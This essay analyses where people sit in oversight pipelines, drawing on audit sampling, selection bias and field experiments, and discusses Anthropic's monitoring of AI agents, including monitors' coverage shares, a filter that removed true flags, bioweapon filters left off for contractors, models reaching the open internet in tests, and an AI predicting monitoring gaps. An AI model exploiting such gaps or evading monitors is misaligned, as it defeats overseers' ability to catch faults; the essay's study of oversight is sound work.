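# Choosing What to Check or Confirming What a Machine Flags: Where People Sit in AI Oversight

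## The stages of an oversight pipeline and where people can enter

Human oversight of an automated system means that people watch what the system does and can step in when it goes wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, goes a little further in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), where at least one person has to monitor the system, evaluate its decisions and be able to intervene. People did similar work long before AI, such as auditing tax returns, inspecting factory parts and reading medical scans.

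Much of this work involves more material than people can read, so someone or something has to choose what they look at. People can make that choice themselves, or a machine can make it and leave people to confirm or reject what it flags. Oversight therefore depends on more than the reviewers' skill. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, argues that it depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers at all.

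AI companies are an extreme case. Each week, automated monitors at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI agents working inside the company, and people read about 50 of them, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the weekly total must be between 50 million and 100 million, and people read at most one in a million.

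### From scope to feedback

Suppose a social media platform wants to find posts that break its rules. Each post is a *record*, an item that overseers could examine. In other settings, a record might be a tax return, a scan or the transcript of an AI agent's session. A *fault* is whatever the overseers are looking for in a record, such as a violation or an error.

The pipeline starts with scope, the choice of which records to cover. The platform might cover public posts but not private messages, or widely spoken languages but not less common ones. Later stages can't make up for a gap in scope because they never receive the missing records.

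The next stage is selection, because there are usually far too many records in scope to review them all. A moderator might browse the records and pick some. A large platform is more likely to use a *monitor*, an automated system that scores records, to put a *flag* on those that may contain a fault. The flagged posts then wait in a *review queue*.

A person or a machine then examines the selected records. The EDPS describes content moderators who have seconds to assess each item a machine has flagged, so their examination is fairly superficial.

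Deciding what happens to a record is a separate job from examining it, though one person often does both. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with its own level of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In those offices, the algorithm's category could stand even when an adviser had examined the case and disagreed.

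The last stage is feedback. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) presents a tool for evaluating documents with a language model, in which reviewers write their own evaluation before seeing the machine's. They can mark the machine's reasoning as wrong and explain why, and the tool uses a log of these corrections to improve later evaluations. The pipeline then becomes a loop, because the records people happen to examine this month affect how the machine treats next month's records. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of how organisations put responsible-AI principles into practice. It found that the mechanisms often detect or document problems in one part of a system but rarely connect to human accountability in a closed loop.

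### Who selects and who judges

In *upstream human selection*, people decide which records are examined. In *downstream human verification*, a machine selects the records and people confirm or reject its verdict. Other arrangements are possible, because a machine can also judge the records and records can be selected at random.

| | A person judges | A machine judges |
|---|---|---|
| A person selects | A tax inspector picks a return that looks odd and goes through it | A police officer pulls over a driver, and a breathalyser gives the verdict |
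| A machine selects | A bank's software holds a card payment, and an employee approves or refuses it | Mail software picks out a suspicious attachment, and a virus scanner deletes it |
| Chance selects | A self-checkout till picks a shopper at random, and a clerk checks the basket | An airport gate picks a passenger at random, and a swab machine tests for explosives |

The tax inspector and the police officer are doing upstream human selection, and the bank employee is doing downstream human verification. The clerk at the till carries out a *random audit*, an examination of records drawn by chance with known probabilities. Someone who pulls a few records without a system and hopes they are representative is doing haphazard sampling, which belongs in the top row with the inspector.

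A pipeline can move from the left column to the right without anyone changing its design. If the bank employee approves whatever the software suggests, mainly because the software suggested it, the software is making the decision in practice. The EDPS treats such decisions as automated in effect and notes that the term "quasi-automation" is used for them. The usual cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's verdict, or to assume nothing is wrong when it raises no alert, despite evidence to the contrary.

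Large pipelines also tend to pass through several cells in a row. In 2026 Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the open internet during tests, and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That was still too many for people to read, so the company used its own models again, along with tools for inspecting their internals, to work out what had happened.

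### A running example with 100,000 records

Suppose 100 of 100,000 records contain a fault, and people have time to review 1,000 records. The *base rate*, the share of all records that contain a fault, is 0.1 percent. Suppose also, for now, that reviewers recognise every fault they see and never mark a clean record as faulty.

A random draw of 1,000 records contains 1 fault on average, and about 37 percent of such draws contain none. People who know where faults tend to occur should find more. If the records they choose are faulty at ten times the base rate, their 1,000 contain 10 faults.

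Suppose a monitor now scores all 100,000 records and flags 1,000 of them, of which 80 are faulty. *Recall* is the share of all faults that a check finds, so the monitor's recall is 80 out of 100, or 80 percent. *Precision* is the share of flagged records that contain a fault, so its precision is 80 out of 1,000, or 8 percent. The remaining 920 flags are *false alarms*, flags on clean records. The other 20 faults are among the 99,000 unflagged records, roughly one in every 5,000.

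A precision of 8 percent does not by itself show that the monitor is bad. It wrongly flags 920 of 99,900 clean records, which is less than 1 percent of them. False alarms still outnumber correctly flagged faults because there are 999 clean records for every faulty one. If faults were ten times rarer, the same monitor with the same error rates would flag about 8 faulty records and about 920 clean ones, so its precision would drop below 1 percent.

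Real reviewers miss things, of course. If they recognise only half the faults in front of them, this is what remains:

| Source of the 1,000 records | Faults among them | Faults that reviewers recognise | Faults that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 1 on average | 0.5 | 99.5 |
| Human choice at ten times the base rate | 10 | 5 | 95 |
| Monitor's flags | 80 | 40 | 60 |

Of the 60 faults that get past the monitor and its reviewers, 20 are in records that nobody opened. The other 40 are in records that a person read and passed, and those records now look safer than before. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, describes how the handover to a human can "launder" an unvalidated result into one that seems to have human approval. The survey concludes that human review is one more verification stage, and that someone has to establish its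 reliability like that of any other.

Reviewers using the monitor find far more faults in this example, but that result depends on the assumed rates. The number of faults found is the number in the reviewed records times the share that reviewers recognise, and either can change. To match the monitor, people choosing for themselves would have to select faults at 80 times the base rate, which looks hopeless. But if the faults have changed since the monitor's makers built it, its 1,000 flags might contain only 5 of the 100, half as many as the 10 in the records people choose themselves. The recognition rate also need not be the same in every arrangement. A reviewer who works through 920 false alarms may well recognise a smaller share of faults than one who opened a file because something about it already looked wrong. To reverse the original ranking, though, the monitor's reviewers would have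 to recognise faults at less than an eighth of the rate of people who choose their own records.

A second automated stage may also filter the flags before people see any, as in Anthropic's pipeline. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the company's figures in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true ones. In the running example, a filter like that would leave reviewers with about 5 false alarms instead of 920, but with fewer than 40 of the 80 real faults, of which they would recognise fewer than 20. Whether the reduction in false alarms justifies that loss depends on how reviewers use the time they save.

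### People at work before any flag appears

People make many of the choices in an oversight pipeline before any case reaches a reviewer. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) distinguish the "strategic" decision-maker, who picks an algorithm and the goals it should serve, from the "practical" one, who decides individual cases with the algorithm's advice. Their example is an employment service that recommends training for job seekers. If the practical decision-makers are free to overrule every recommendation, the strategic one has no control over the result. Even if they are allowed to change only a small fraction of cases, the strategic decision-maker can choose the wrong algorithm by failing to allow for those changes, so the two can work against each other without noticing.

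One early choice is the threshold, the score above which a record gets a flag. Suppose the monitor's owners lower it to catch more faults, and the monitor now flags 5,000 records that contain 95 of the 100 faults. Recall has risen from 80 to 95 percent, but people can still read only 1,000 records. If they read the flagged records in no particular order, they will see about 19 faults, down from 80. If they start with the highest scores, they will read the same 1,000 records as before and still see 80 faults.

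Someone also has to write the criteria for a fault and keep them up to date. Anthropic's older page *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes staff who continually refine the rules and thresholds that trigger automated actions and reviews. The same staff queue cases for human review to settle borderline ones and to audit the automated systems.

People also decide how much of the traffic the monitor reads. In the description of Anthropic's internal monitoring that thezvi quotes, one monitor reads every output with extended reasoning from the most common agent set-ups. Another reads a quarter of the exchanges in which a coding agent might do something with real impact. For other internal traffic, the company monitors 0.2 percent of exchanges with signs of tool use, plus 0.02 percent of everything, and admits that this last layer isn't consistent. It doesn't monitor some non-coding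 uses at all, though it logs most of them. The company can revise these shares, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that it extended monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

Sometimes a source ends up exempt without anyone quite intending it. Anthropic runs filters that are supposed to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging for review, so reviewers could not have caught anything there.

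Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human turn from the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get past the safeguards. Staff read the 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This was a sensible use of limited reading time, and the result is somewhat reassuring. But according to The Next Web's account, staff read only flagged transcripts, so their review offers little evidence about what Sonnet 5 may have missed. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have other gaps of this sort that it didn't know about.

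### What to ask of each arrangement

Wherever people sit in a pipeline, the questions to ask are what the arrangement misses, how anyone would know, and how somebody could game it.

Pistillo and colleagues trace misses in the oversight of AI agents to gaps in coverage, failures of the monitor and failures of the reviewers. The running example so far includes only the last two. If the monitor never received a tenth of the faulty records and everything else stayed the same, it would flag 72 instead of 80, and reviewers would recognise 36.

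Misses are harder to measure. We know about the 20 unflagged faults only because the example assumes them. A real overseer can roughly estimate precision from the flags and the reviewers' verdicts, but calculating recall requires the total number of faults, which nobody has counted. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting faults across all the AI agents' activity and counting how many get past both monitors and people. Airport security already does something similar by projecting fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind for people who review AI agents' work, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its own human review step.

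Any pattern in what gets checked makes oversight easier to game. In the passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic concedes that an AI sufficiently aware of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring. People who choose what to check also have habits. For example, an employee who notices that the auditor always starts with the largest invoices can keep the false ones small.

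## How people choose what to check, and the errors this brings

When people decide which 1,000 of 100,000 records to open, they may pick without any system, use their judgement of where the risk lies, respond to complaints, or work from a standing list of who gets checked and who doesn't. These methods draw on different information, so they miss different faults. Much of the evidence about them comes from financial auditing, where auditors have long had to judge a company's accounts after checking a small part of them.

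### Haphazard sampling

Auditors who sample haphazardly should still try to avoid conscious bias, such as skipping items that are hard to find. This guidance comes from an auditing standard quoted in *Thematic review* (2023), a study of seven large firms by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council. In principle, the selector uses no information about the records, but people can hardly help noticing which ones are large or close to hand.

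Some experts on audit sampling advised auditors who pick items haphazardly to take up to twice as many, to offset any bias. Hall, Herron and colleagues (2001) tested that advice in *The effectiveness of increasing sample size* with 142 people, who were final-year accounting students according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 22* (2001). The participants picked haphazard samples from two simulated populations, one of items in inventory bins and one of vouchers. The size and location of items influenced their choices, so some items were over-represented. Larger samples reduced this over-representation only slightly in one population and made no statistically significant difference in the other.

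A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for a reviewer's tendency to pick certain kinds of items. Suppose that half the records in the running example are long and half are short, and that 80 of the 100 faults are in long ones. A reviewer who picks 700 short records for every 300 long ones will find an average of 0.76 faults per 1,000 records, which gives an estimate of 76 faults in total instead of 100. Picking 2,000 records in the same way gives the same average estimate. The preference for short records wouldn't bias the estimate if long and short records were equally likely to be faulty, but the reviewer usually can't know that in advance.

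Hall and another group of colleagues studied the causes in 2012 with three experiments in which people picked entries from lists. According to their summary, *Haphazard Sampling* (2013), they expected people to save effort, aim for a varied sample and react to how the entries looked. The haphazard samples differed from random ones in several ways, and the researchers concluded that haphazard sampling may not be a reliable substitute for random sampling. A random draw sometimes takes two neighbouring entries, so someone who avoids such pairs for the sake of variety makes the sample less like a random one.

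These habits also limit what an auditor can conclude from a sample. The FRC warns that errors extrapolated from a haphazard sample are less likely to represent the error rate in the whole population. The auditor cannot calculate a margin of error either, because nobody knows how likely each item was to be chosen.

Auditors nevertheless relied heavily on such methods. A survey from around 2000 of practitioners in accounting firms, companies and government offices found that 85 percent of their recent sampling applications were nonstatistical, according to Gilbertson and Herron's *Audit Sampling Methods And Juror Negligence Awards*. An application counts as nonstatistical if the sample size, the selection or the evaluation of the results departs from statistical theory, so the term covers more than haphazard picking.

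That figure is now old, and practice at the largest firms seems to have changed. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, asked six of these firms about their policies rather than counting sampling applications. The firms split evenly between statistical and nonstatistical sampling for testing a company's internal controls, but four of the six emphasised statistical methods for testing individual transactions and balances. All six still used haphazard selection somewhere. In tests of transactions and balances, three of them required a larger sample to compensate, a remedy that had barely worked in the 2001 experiment.

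The FRC later found audit teams that had recorded their selection method as "Random" when they had picked items haphazardly. Companies can now usually export their transactions to a file, so drawing a random sample takes little effort. Haphazard picking is still appropriate in some stock counts, where the auditor starts from goods on the warehouse floor and checks that they appear in the books. All seven firms agreed to consider changing their guidance to make random selection the clear preference.

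### Judgement, complaints and standing lists

An auditor who selects by risk chooses items using their understanding of the business, an assessment of what could go wrong and the features of the items themselves. The selection isn't meant to be representative. Most firms in the FRC's review directed their staff to high-value items and signs of fraud, though two gave limited guidance that was almost entirely about size. Staff rarely recorded why they had chosen an item. When they did, the reason was usually a cut-off such as half of "performance materiality", a limit that auditors set to keep undetected errors from adding up to something serious. If that limit were £1.2 million, the team would pick everything above £600,000. Such a cut-off may be sensible, but on its own it leaves out everything else the team knows about the business.

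People who choose what to check by risk leave out the places nobody thought were risky. In the running example, people who used their judgement read 1,000 records and found 10 faults. Suppose they took those records from a category of 5,000 that they considered risky, and that it contains 50 of the 100 faults. If they check only that category, they won't find the other 50, however carefully they read.

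Judgement also affects how many records people check. Firms let their auditors take a smaller sample if other work has provided some assurance. The FRC found that some teams overestimated that assurance and tested too few items to support a conclusion.

Reviewers who respond to complaints rely on someone outside the oversight team noticing a problem. Complaints can contain information that no reviewer would have had. But a customer is likely to report being overcharged and probably won't report being undercharged. Complaints also leave out people who don't know that a decision affected them or don't know where to complain. User reports on social media have these limits and others.

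A standing list applies an earlier decision, such as exempting a trusted supplier or checking every shipment from a firm with past violations. This saves the effort of deciding again but misses later changes, such as the supplier getting new owners. Anthropic's contractor platforms were in effect on an exempt list for almost a year. A list of people who are always checked can also seem justified by its results, because faults are found only among the people on it.

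### Generalising from a selected sample

People tend to form a view of the records they didn't read after reading the ones they selected. *Selection neglect* is the failure to allow for how a sample was chosen when drawing conclusions from it. Suppose 100 of 100,000 records are faulty, and people check 1,000 records and find 10 of the faults. Someone who hears that 10 of 1,000 records were faulty might conclude that 1 percent of all records are, which would mean 1,000 faults. That estimate is too high because the people who picked the 1,000 records were looking for faulty ones.

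*Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment on this. Each participant had a virtual urn of 100 red and blue balls, equally likely to contain 10, 40 or 60 red ones. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls, putting each one back before the next draw. It showed the participant every red ball but only about one in ten of the blue ones. The participant then guessed how many balls in the urn were red, for a possible €10, and stated how confident they were.

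This selection rule distorts the picture a great deal. If an urn has 40 red balls, about 87 percent of the balls on display will be red, and even with only 10 red balls in the urn the share is slightly over half. The researchers ran the experiment with three groups of 62 students, who differed only in what they knew about the rule:

| What participants knew | Share of guesses that chose 60 red balls |
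|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3 percent |
| That they saw only some of the draws | 53.1 percent |
| Nothing about hidden draws | 56.6 percent |

Since each urn was equally likely, the right share was about a third. People who knew the exact rule came close to it, so they could correct for a biased sample. Those who didn't know the rule mostly guessed as though the sample were random, and warning them that some draws were missing made little difference. Having studied statistics didn't prevent the error.

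Confidence rose over the ten rounds in all three groups, and people who didn't know the rule were no less confident on average. Yet they had good reason to be suspicious, because they knew that no urn was more than 60 percent red and often saw samples that were almost entirely red.

Students guessing about coloured balls differ from managers reading an audit report, and nobody paid the students for stating their confidence accurately. Still, the result makes the missing paperwork in the FRC's review look more serious. A manager who hears only that the auditors "focused on higher-risk items" is much like the participants who knew that some draws were missing. Auditors would help more by stating exactly which records they could have chosen and why they chose these. If they also know each record's chance of selection, they can correct the estimate by weighting.

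López-Pérez and colleagues also mention that when an anti-corruption agency gets better at its job, more scandals reach the news, and people may wrongly conclude that corruption is getting worse. Similarly, an oversight team that gets better at choosing which records to check could lead its managers to think that faults are becoming more common.

### From samples to every transaction

One way to avoid these problems is to check everything. Gilbertson and Herron describe a 1955 case in which a court in Los Angeles required this. A Sears Roebuck store wanted a refund of overpaid tax, and a statistician estimated the amount from a random sample of 33 out of 826 sales days. The estimate was $28,250, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about $24,000 to $32,500. The court rejected the estimate and made the store go through all 826 days. The full check found an overpayment of $26,750.22,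 about $1,500 less than the estimate and within the confidence interval.

Software has since made the court's approach practical for many kinds of records. Auditors can now test every transaction in an account and look into the exceptions. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) gives examples of what they search for, such as revenue above a certain amount, transactions that certain individuals processed, or a shipping date that doesn't match the invoice. A search like this may return dozens or hundreds of items.

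In this kind of downstream human verification, people still do some of the selecting because the auditor writes the criteria. An auditor who once pulled large invoices by hand can now have software pull every invoice above a threshold. The selection is no longer haphazard, but it still depends on the auditor's judgement about risk, including any blind spots. Similarly, if the auditor keeps a standing list of employees whose transactions always get a second look, software that applies the list will keep flagging the same people.

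Testing every transaction also doesn't make auditors certain that the accounts are right. The firms in the FRC's review generally treated data analytics as giving them 20 to 60 percent confidence that a balance was free of serious error, depending on how sophisticated the analysis was. For the most significant risks, they wanted 90 to 95 percent confidence from all their evidence combined. Sampling remained common, partly because some companies couldn't supply good enough data, though one firm expected sampling to become a "last resort".

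The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the audits of US public companies, has amended its standards to cover this kind of work. The Securities and Exchange Commission approved the changes in *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Granting Approval of Amendments* (2024). They apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, according to the PCAOB, so most of the first audits under them will finish in 2027.

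The amendments concern "tests of details", in which an auditor examines details of items in the accounts, such as a transaction's date, amount or terms. If the auditor identifies items for further investigation, that investigation is part of the response to the risk of misstatement. The auditor has to determine whether the items, individually or together, indicate a misstatement or a weakness in the company's controls, which can exist even if the figures are correct.

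Several commenters on the draft asked whether auditors must examine every flagged item or may sample them. The Board left the choice of method open, as long as the evidence is sufficient. Auditors may also group items that have something in common. In the Board's example, hundreds of differences between invoices and payments might all come from exchange rates, and if the contracts allow for that, the auditor can treat them as a group. Unrelated items may need separate treatment. Grouping is a reasonable way to save time, but it depends on the auditor being right about what the items have in common.

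An auditor who picks specific items to test must also determine whether there is a reasonable possibility that the rest contain a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter to readers of the accounts. If there is, the auditor must do further work on them. In the running example, where people read 1,000 records from a risky category, a similar rule would require them to consider the records outside that category, which contain 50 faults.

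Some commenters also asked what happens if software tests a whole population and flags nothing. The Board declined to say whether that would be enough, because circumstances vary too much. It did discuss a test that uses a company's own data to match the quantities it invoiced with the quantities it shipped. The auditor may also need to look at a sample of outside documents, such as customers' purchase orders. I think fraud is one clear reason, since a company that invents both a sale and its shipment would pass the test.

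The amendments don't specifically address artificial intelligence. The American Institute of CPAs, a professional body for accountants, has since issued guidance on it. Bacudo (2026) describes this guidance in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*. The guidance covers companies' use of AI in financial reporting and auditors' use of it in their own work. According to the guidance, AI can distort evidence and judgements unless firms strengthen their controls, supervision and scepticism.

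### Knowledge that no data field holds

The best argument for letting people choose what to check is that they may know things that are missing from the software's data. An auditor visiting a warehouse may see dust on stock that is recorded as fast-selling. A finance manager may answer every question easily except those about one subsidiary. Neither observation appears in the transaction file, and an auditor limited to reviewing flagged items could not act on either.

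Regulators give this argument some support. The PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, expects AI to make accounting stronger but thinks it can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*). The FRC treats professional judgement as essential to good sampling, and praised one team for understanding its population well, picking specific items by risk and documenting its reasoning. These opinions are informed, but they don't measure how often auditors' hunches lead them to a fault.

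In the running example, such knowledge would be most useful for finding the 20 faults that the monitor missed among 99,000 unflagged records. Suppose something an auditor saw on a visit leads them to check 100 of those records, and 2 are faulty. That is about 100 times the fault rate expected from a random draw of unflagged records. Checking 100 typical flagged records would turn up more faults, 8 rather than 2, but the monitor can already find those.

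People who choose what to check can follow a good hunch, but they can also pick whatever is large or easy to reach, and they may not be able to tell the difference. Auditors could write down their reason for choosing a record before opening it, and later count how often each kind of reason led them to a fault. They could then compare those rates with the rates for records picked by an algorithm or at random.

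## Human selection tested against algorithms and random draws

Several regulators have let researchers compare their officials' choices with those of an algorithm or a random draw, with conflicting results. Tax inspectors in Senegal chose better than a risk-scoring algorithm, while restaurant inspectors in an American city chose worse than a simple average of past violations. In both places, inspectors could also skip selected cases, which makes the results harder to interpret.

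### Half of Senegal's tax audits

Until 2018, Senegal's tax inspectors chose which firms to audit without a formula, though they had some rules of thumb, such as avoiding small firms and those audited recently. The tax administration then let a team of economists use a risk score to choose some of the firms, as Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues describe in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (2022).

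The score combined ten warning signs. Four were discrepancies, such as a firm declaring lower sales than customs records and government contracts suggested. The other six were anomalies, such as an unusually low profit margin for its kind of firm. The economists gave discrepancies more weight because a low margin may only mean that a firm is badly run. They added up the signs over four years and ranked the firms in each tax office. They preferred a formula to machine learning, partly because inspectors could understand it and partly because Senegal had few digital records of past audits to train a model on.

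Inspectors chose half of the full audits, in which a team visits the firm, and the score supplied the other half. Desk audits, which a single inspector does from the office, also included some firms drawn at random.

Inspectors selected audits better than the algorithm did, according to *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026). They were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the algorithm selected, and those audits detected 47 percent less evasion. The algorithm's audits were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

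These figures have changed between versions. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) originally gave 18 percentage points and 89 percent. Bachas and colleagues later put the lower figures in the abstract, without explaining the change there or in the documentation for the data and code. The 2022 draft, which used incomplete data on audit results, had found similar rates of evasion in both halves. Brockmeyer (2024) still reported in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* that the two methods detected similar amounts. None of these versions puts the algorithm clearly ahead, but the size of the inspectors' advantage is uncertain.

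The comparison is also flawed because the inspectors who had chosen half of the cases carried out the audits too. They could see which cases were not theirs because a spreadsheet marked them "New methods". The economists put each inspector's cases in random order, and the head of the tax administration urged staff to follow that order, but nobody could enforce it. Inspectors could therefore put off the algorithm's cases or work less hard on them.

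If inspectors carry out fewer of the audits an algorithm chose, that alone can create a gap in detected evasion. Suppose inspectors carried out 60 percent of the audits they had chosen and 43 percent of the algorithm's, and every completed audit found the same amount of evasion. The algorithm's half of the planned audits would have found 28 percent less evasion than the inspectors' half, even though its choices were just as good.

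The inspectors were reluctant to start the algorithm's cases partly because they preferred large firms. The firms they chose had declared 53 percent more turnover on average than the firms the algorithm chose. But the 2022 draft reports that they were less likely to start the algorithm's cases even among firms of similar size.

Favouritism could explain a better result on inspectors' own cases, but so could the information that led them to choose those cases. An inspector who picks a firm after hearing about a hidden warehouse knows where to look during the audit, while a colleague who gets the same firm from a ranking may find nothing. The inspector's advantage is then real, but it depends on the same person choosing and checking the firm. An experiment that changes only how firms are chosen will separate those two steps.

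The draft contains some evidence that favouritism doesn't fully explain the results. The algorithm's cases were more likely than the inspectors' to uncover evasion among firms for which the tax administration had outside data, such as customs records, but less likely among other firms. If inspectors had simply neglected the algorithm's cases, they should have found less in both groups. The administration had outside data for only about 28 percent of taxpayers, so the algorithm often had little information to use.

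A better algorithm might not have helped much, since in the later analysis even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately. For some desk audits, the economists also gave inspectors the firm's combined records or its three main warning signs. Inspectors became more likely to start those audits but did not detect significantly more evasion.

Comparing the algorithm's cases with the randomly drawn desk audits would avoid the favouritism problem, because both carried the same "New methods" mark and inspectors couldn't tell them apart. The comparison would show fairly cleanly whether the score selected cases better than chance, but not whether it selected them better than the inspectors did.

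### Random pollution inspections in Gujarat

Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat compared officials' choices of which plants to inspect with random selection. The state's pollution regulator had too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules required, so it used its own judgement about where to send them. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes an experiment with 960 highly polluting plants, in which researchers randomly assigned 481 to receive extra inspections and left the other 479 as a comparison group. Each plant in the first group was due one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, an average of about three a year. The regulator could not choose which plants got the extra visits.

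In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found that plants assigned extra random inspections received more than twice as many inspections as other plants but complied only slightly better. The researchers attribute this to poor targeting. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than those the regulator chose, so many of the extra visits probably went to plants with little to correct.

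The researchers built a model of the regulator to separate the effect of extra inspections from the effect of choosing them at random. In the model, the regulator receives an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. The researchers estimated the model's main quantities from the experiment and found that the regulator targeted its inspections aggressively. Half of the plants received less than one discretionary inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. In simulations, inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

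Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution. This is consistent with the threefold advantage, because even a weak signal can be very useful when a few plants do most of the harm. Suppose 10 of 100 plants are extreme polluters, and the regulator suspects 20 plants but only 6 of them are extreme polluters, so it has missed the other 4. Ten inspections chosen at random from the suspects would still reach 3 extreme polluters on average, compared with 1 if they were chosen at random from all 100 plants.

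The threefold figure depends on a model that assumes the regulator is trying to cut pollution as much as possible. A corrupt official could use the same knowledge to keep inspectors away from the dirtiest plants. The experiment sets a fairly low bar for human judgement, because the random draw used no information about the plants. In the running example, people's own choices also easily beat a random draw but do much worse than the monitor's flags.

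### Workplaces, tax returns and restaurants

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1 percent of the workplaces they oversee. One OSHA programme assigned some of its inspections at random, which let researchers compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that were not selected. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 percent, according to Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*.

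The researchers then used machine learning to estimate that, with the same number of inspections, OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most. They estimated that it could have done nearly as well by choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries. The two rules can select different workplaces because a dangerous factory whose managers ignore inspectors ranks high on expected injuries but low on injuries that an inspection would prevent.

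Johnson, Levine and Toffel explain in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) that OSHA tends to prioritize workplaces with high past injury rates. A workplace with a bad record may not be among the most dangerous today. For example, it may have replaced the machine that caused the injuries, or it may have had an unlucky year.

The algorithm outperformed OSHA's existing way of choosing which workplaces to inspect, which relied heavily on old records. This is weaker evidence that it would outperform inspectors with local knowledge, whose judgement the researchers did not test separately. The gains are also estimates, because nobody sent inspectors out under the new rules. For the same reason, the study can't show whether inspectors would have followed those rules.

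A study of Italian tax audits has a similar limitation but tests a more modest change. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used tax returns and audits of sole proprietors, with a method designed to account for people having chosen which returns to audit. They estimate that replacing the least promising 10 percent of audits with the algorithm's choices would raise detected evasion by as much as 38 percent. To reach 38 percent, the new audits would have to detect, on average, at least 3.8 times as much evasion as the existing ones. Officials would still choose 90 percent of the audits, so a tax office could try this and still use most of what its staff know.

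The restaurant study, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022), did give inspectors restaurants chosen by an algorithm. In early 2016, a large American city asked its inspectors to rank the restaurants in their areas in the order they planned to visit them. The city also produced two other rankings, one based only on the average number of violations at past inspections and one from a machine-learning model that combined past violations with data from the review site Yelp. It then combined the top restaurants from all three rankings into one randomly ordered list and asked the inspectors to work down it.

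The researchers counted a minor violation as 1 point, a critical one as 2 and one likely to cause food-borne illness as 5. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 points when inspected, and those that an algorithm had ranked highly averaged about 5 points more. The two algorithms did about equally well, though the sample was too small to rule out a substantial difference.

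The inspectors didn't work down the city's list of 1,042 restaurants. They visited 361, including 58 percent of those that only they had put in the top 20, but 27 percent and 29 percent of those that came from just one of the algorithms. Nearly all the inspectors favoured their own choices.

The same habit would lead people to find fewer faults in the running example. Suppose they receive a long list with equal numbers of records they chose themselves, of which 1 percent are faulty, and records the monitor flagged, of which 8 percent are faulty. If they open both kinds equally often, the 1,000 records they open contain 45 faults. If they open their own choices twice as often, they find only about 33.

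Inspectors most often mentioned distance, which the algorithms ignored, as a reason to depart from the list. But Glaeser and colleagues found that an unvisited restaurant from an algorithm's ranking was often closer than the one the inspector visited next. The inspectors' choices weren't significantly more overdue for a visit either, and there was little sign that inspectors focused on more serious violations or more popular restaurants. In *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, the published version of the study, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2023) conclude that inspectors departed from the recommendations partly to serve other goals, but without achieving those goals much better.

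Dislike of algorithms probably wasn't the main reason. The city had said only that its data team had added restaurants more likely to have violations, and inspectors reportedly liked the idea of using data. They may have trusted their own rules of thumb. People involved in the trial said inspectors associated violations with older businesses, chains and seafood restaurants, among others. The restaurants inspectors ranked highly had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 3.2 years for the simpler algorithm's choices and 1.7 for the other algorithm's.

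The researchers don't know how clean the unvisited restaurants were. If inspectors had visited only the restaurants that the algorithms ranked as most suspicious, the algorithms would look better than they were. The visited restaurants did not rank unusually high, which makes that bias less likely, but inspectors might notice things that a ranking doesn't capture. The inspectors had also ranked restaurants by when they intended to visit, so their lists may not have reflected only where they expected violations.

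### What the algorithm is trying to find

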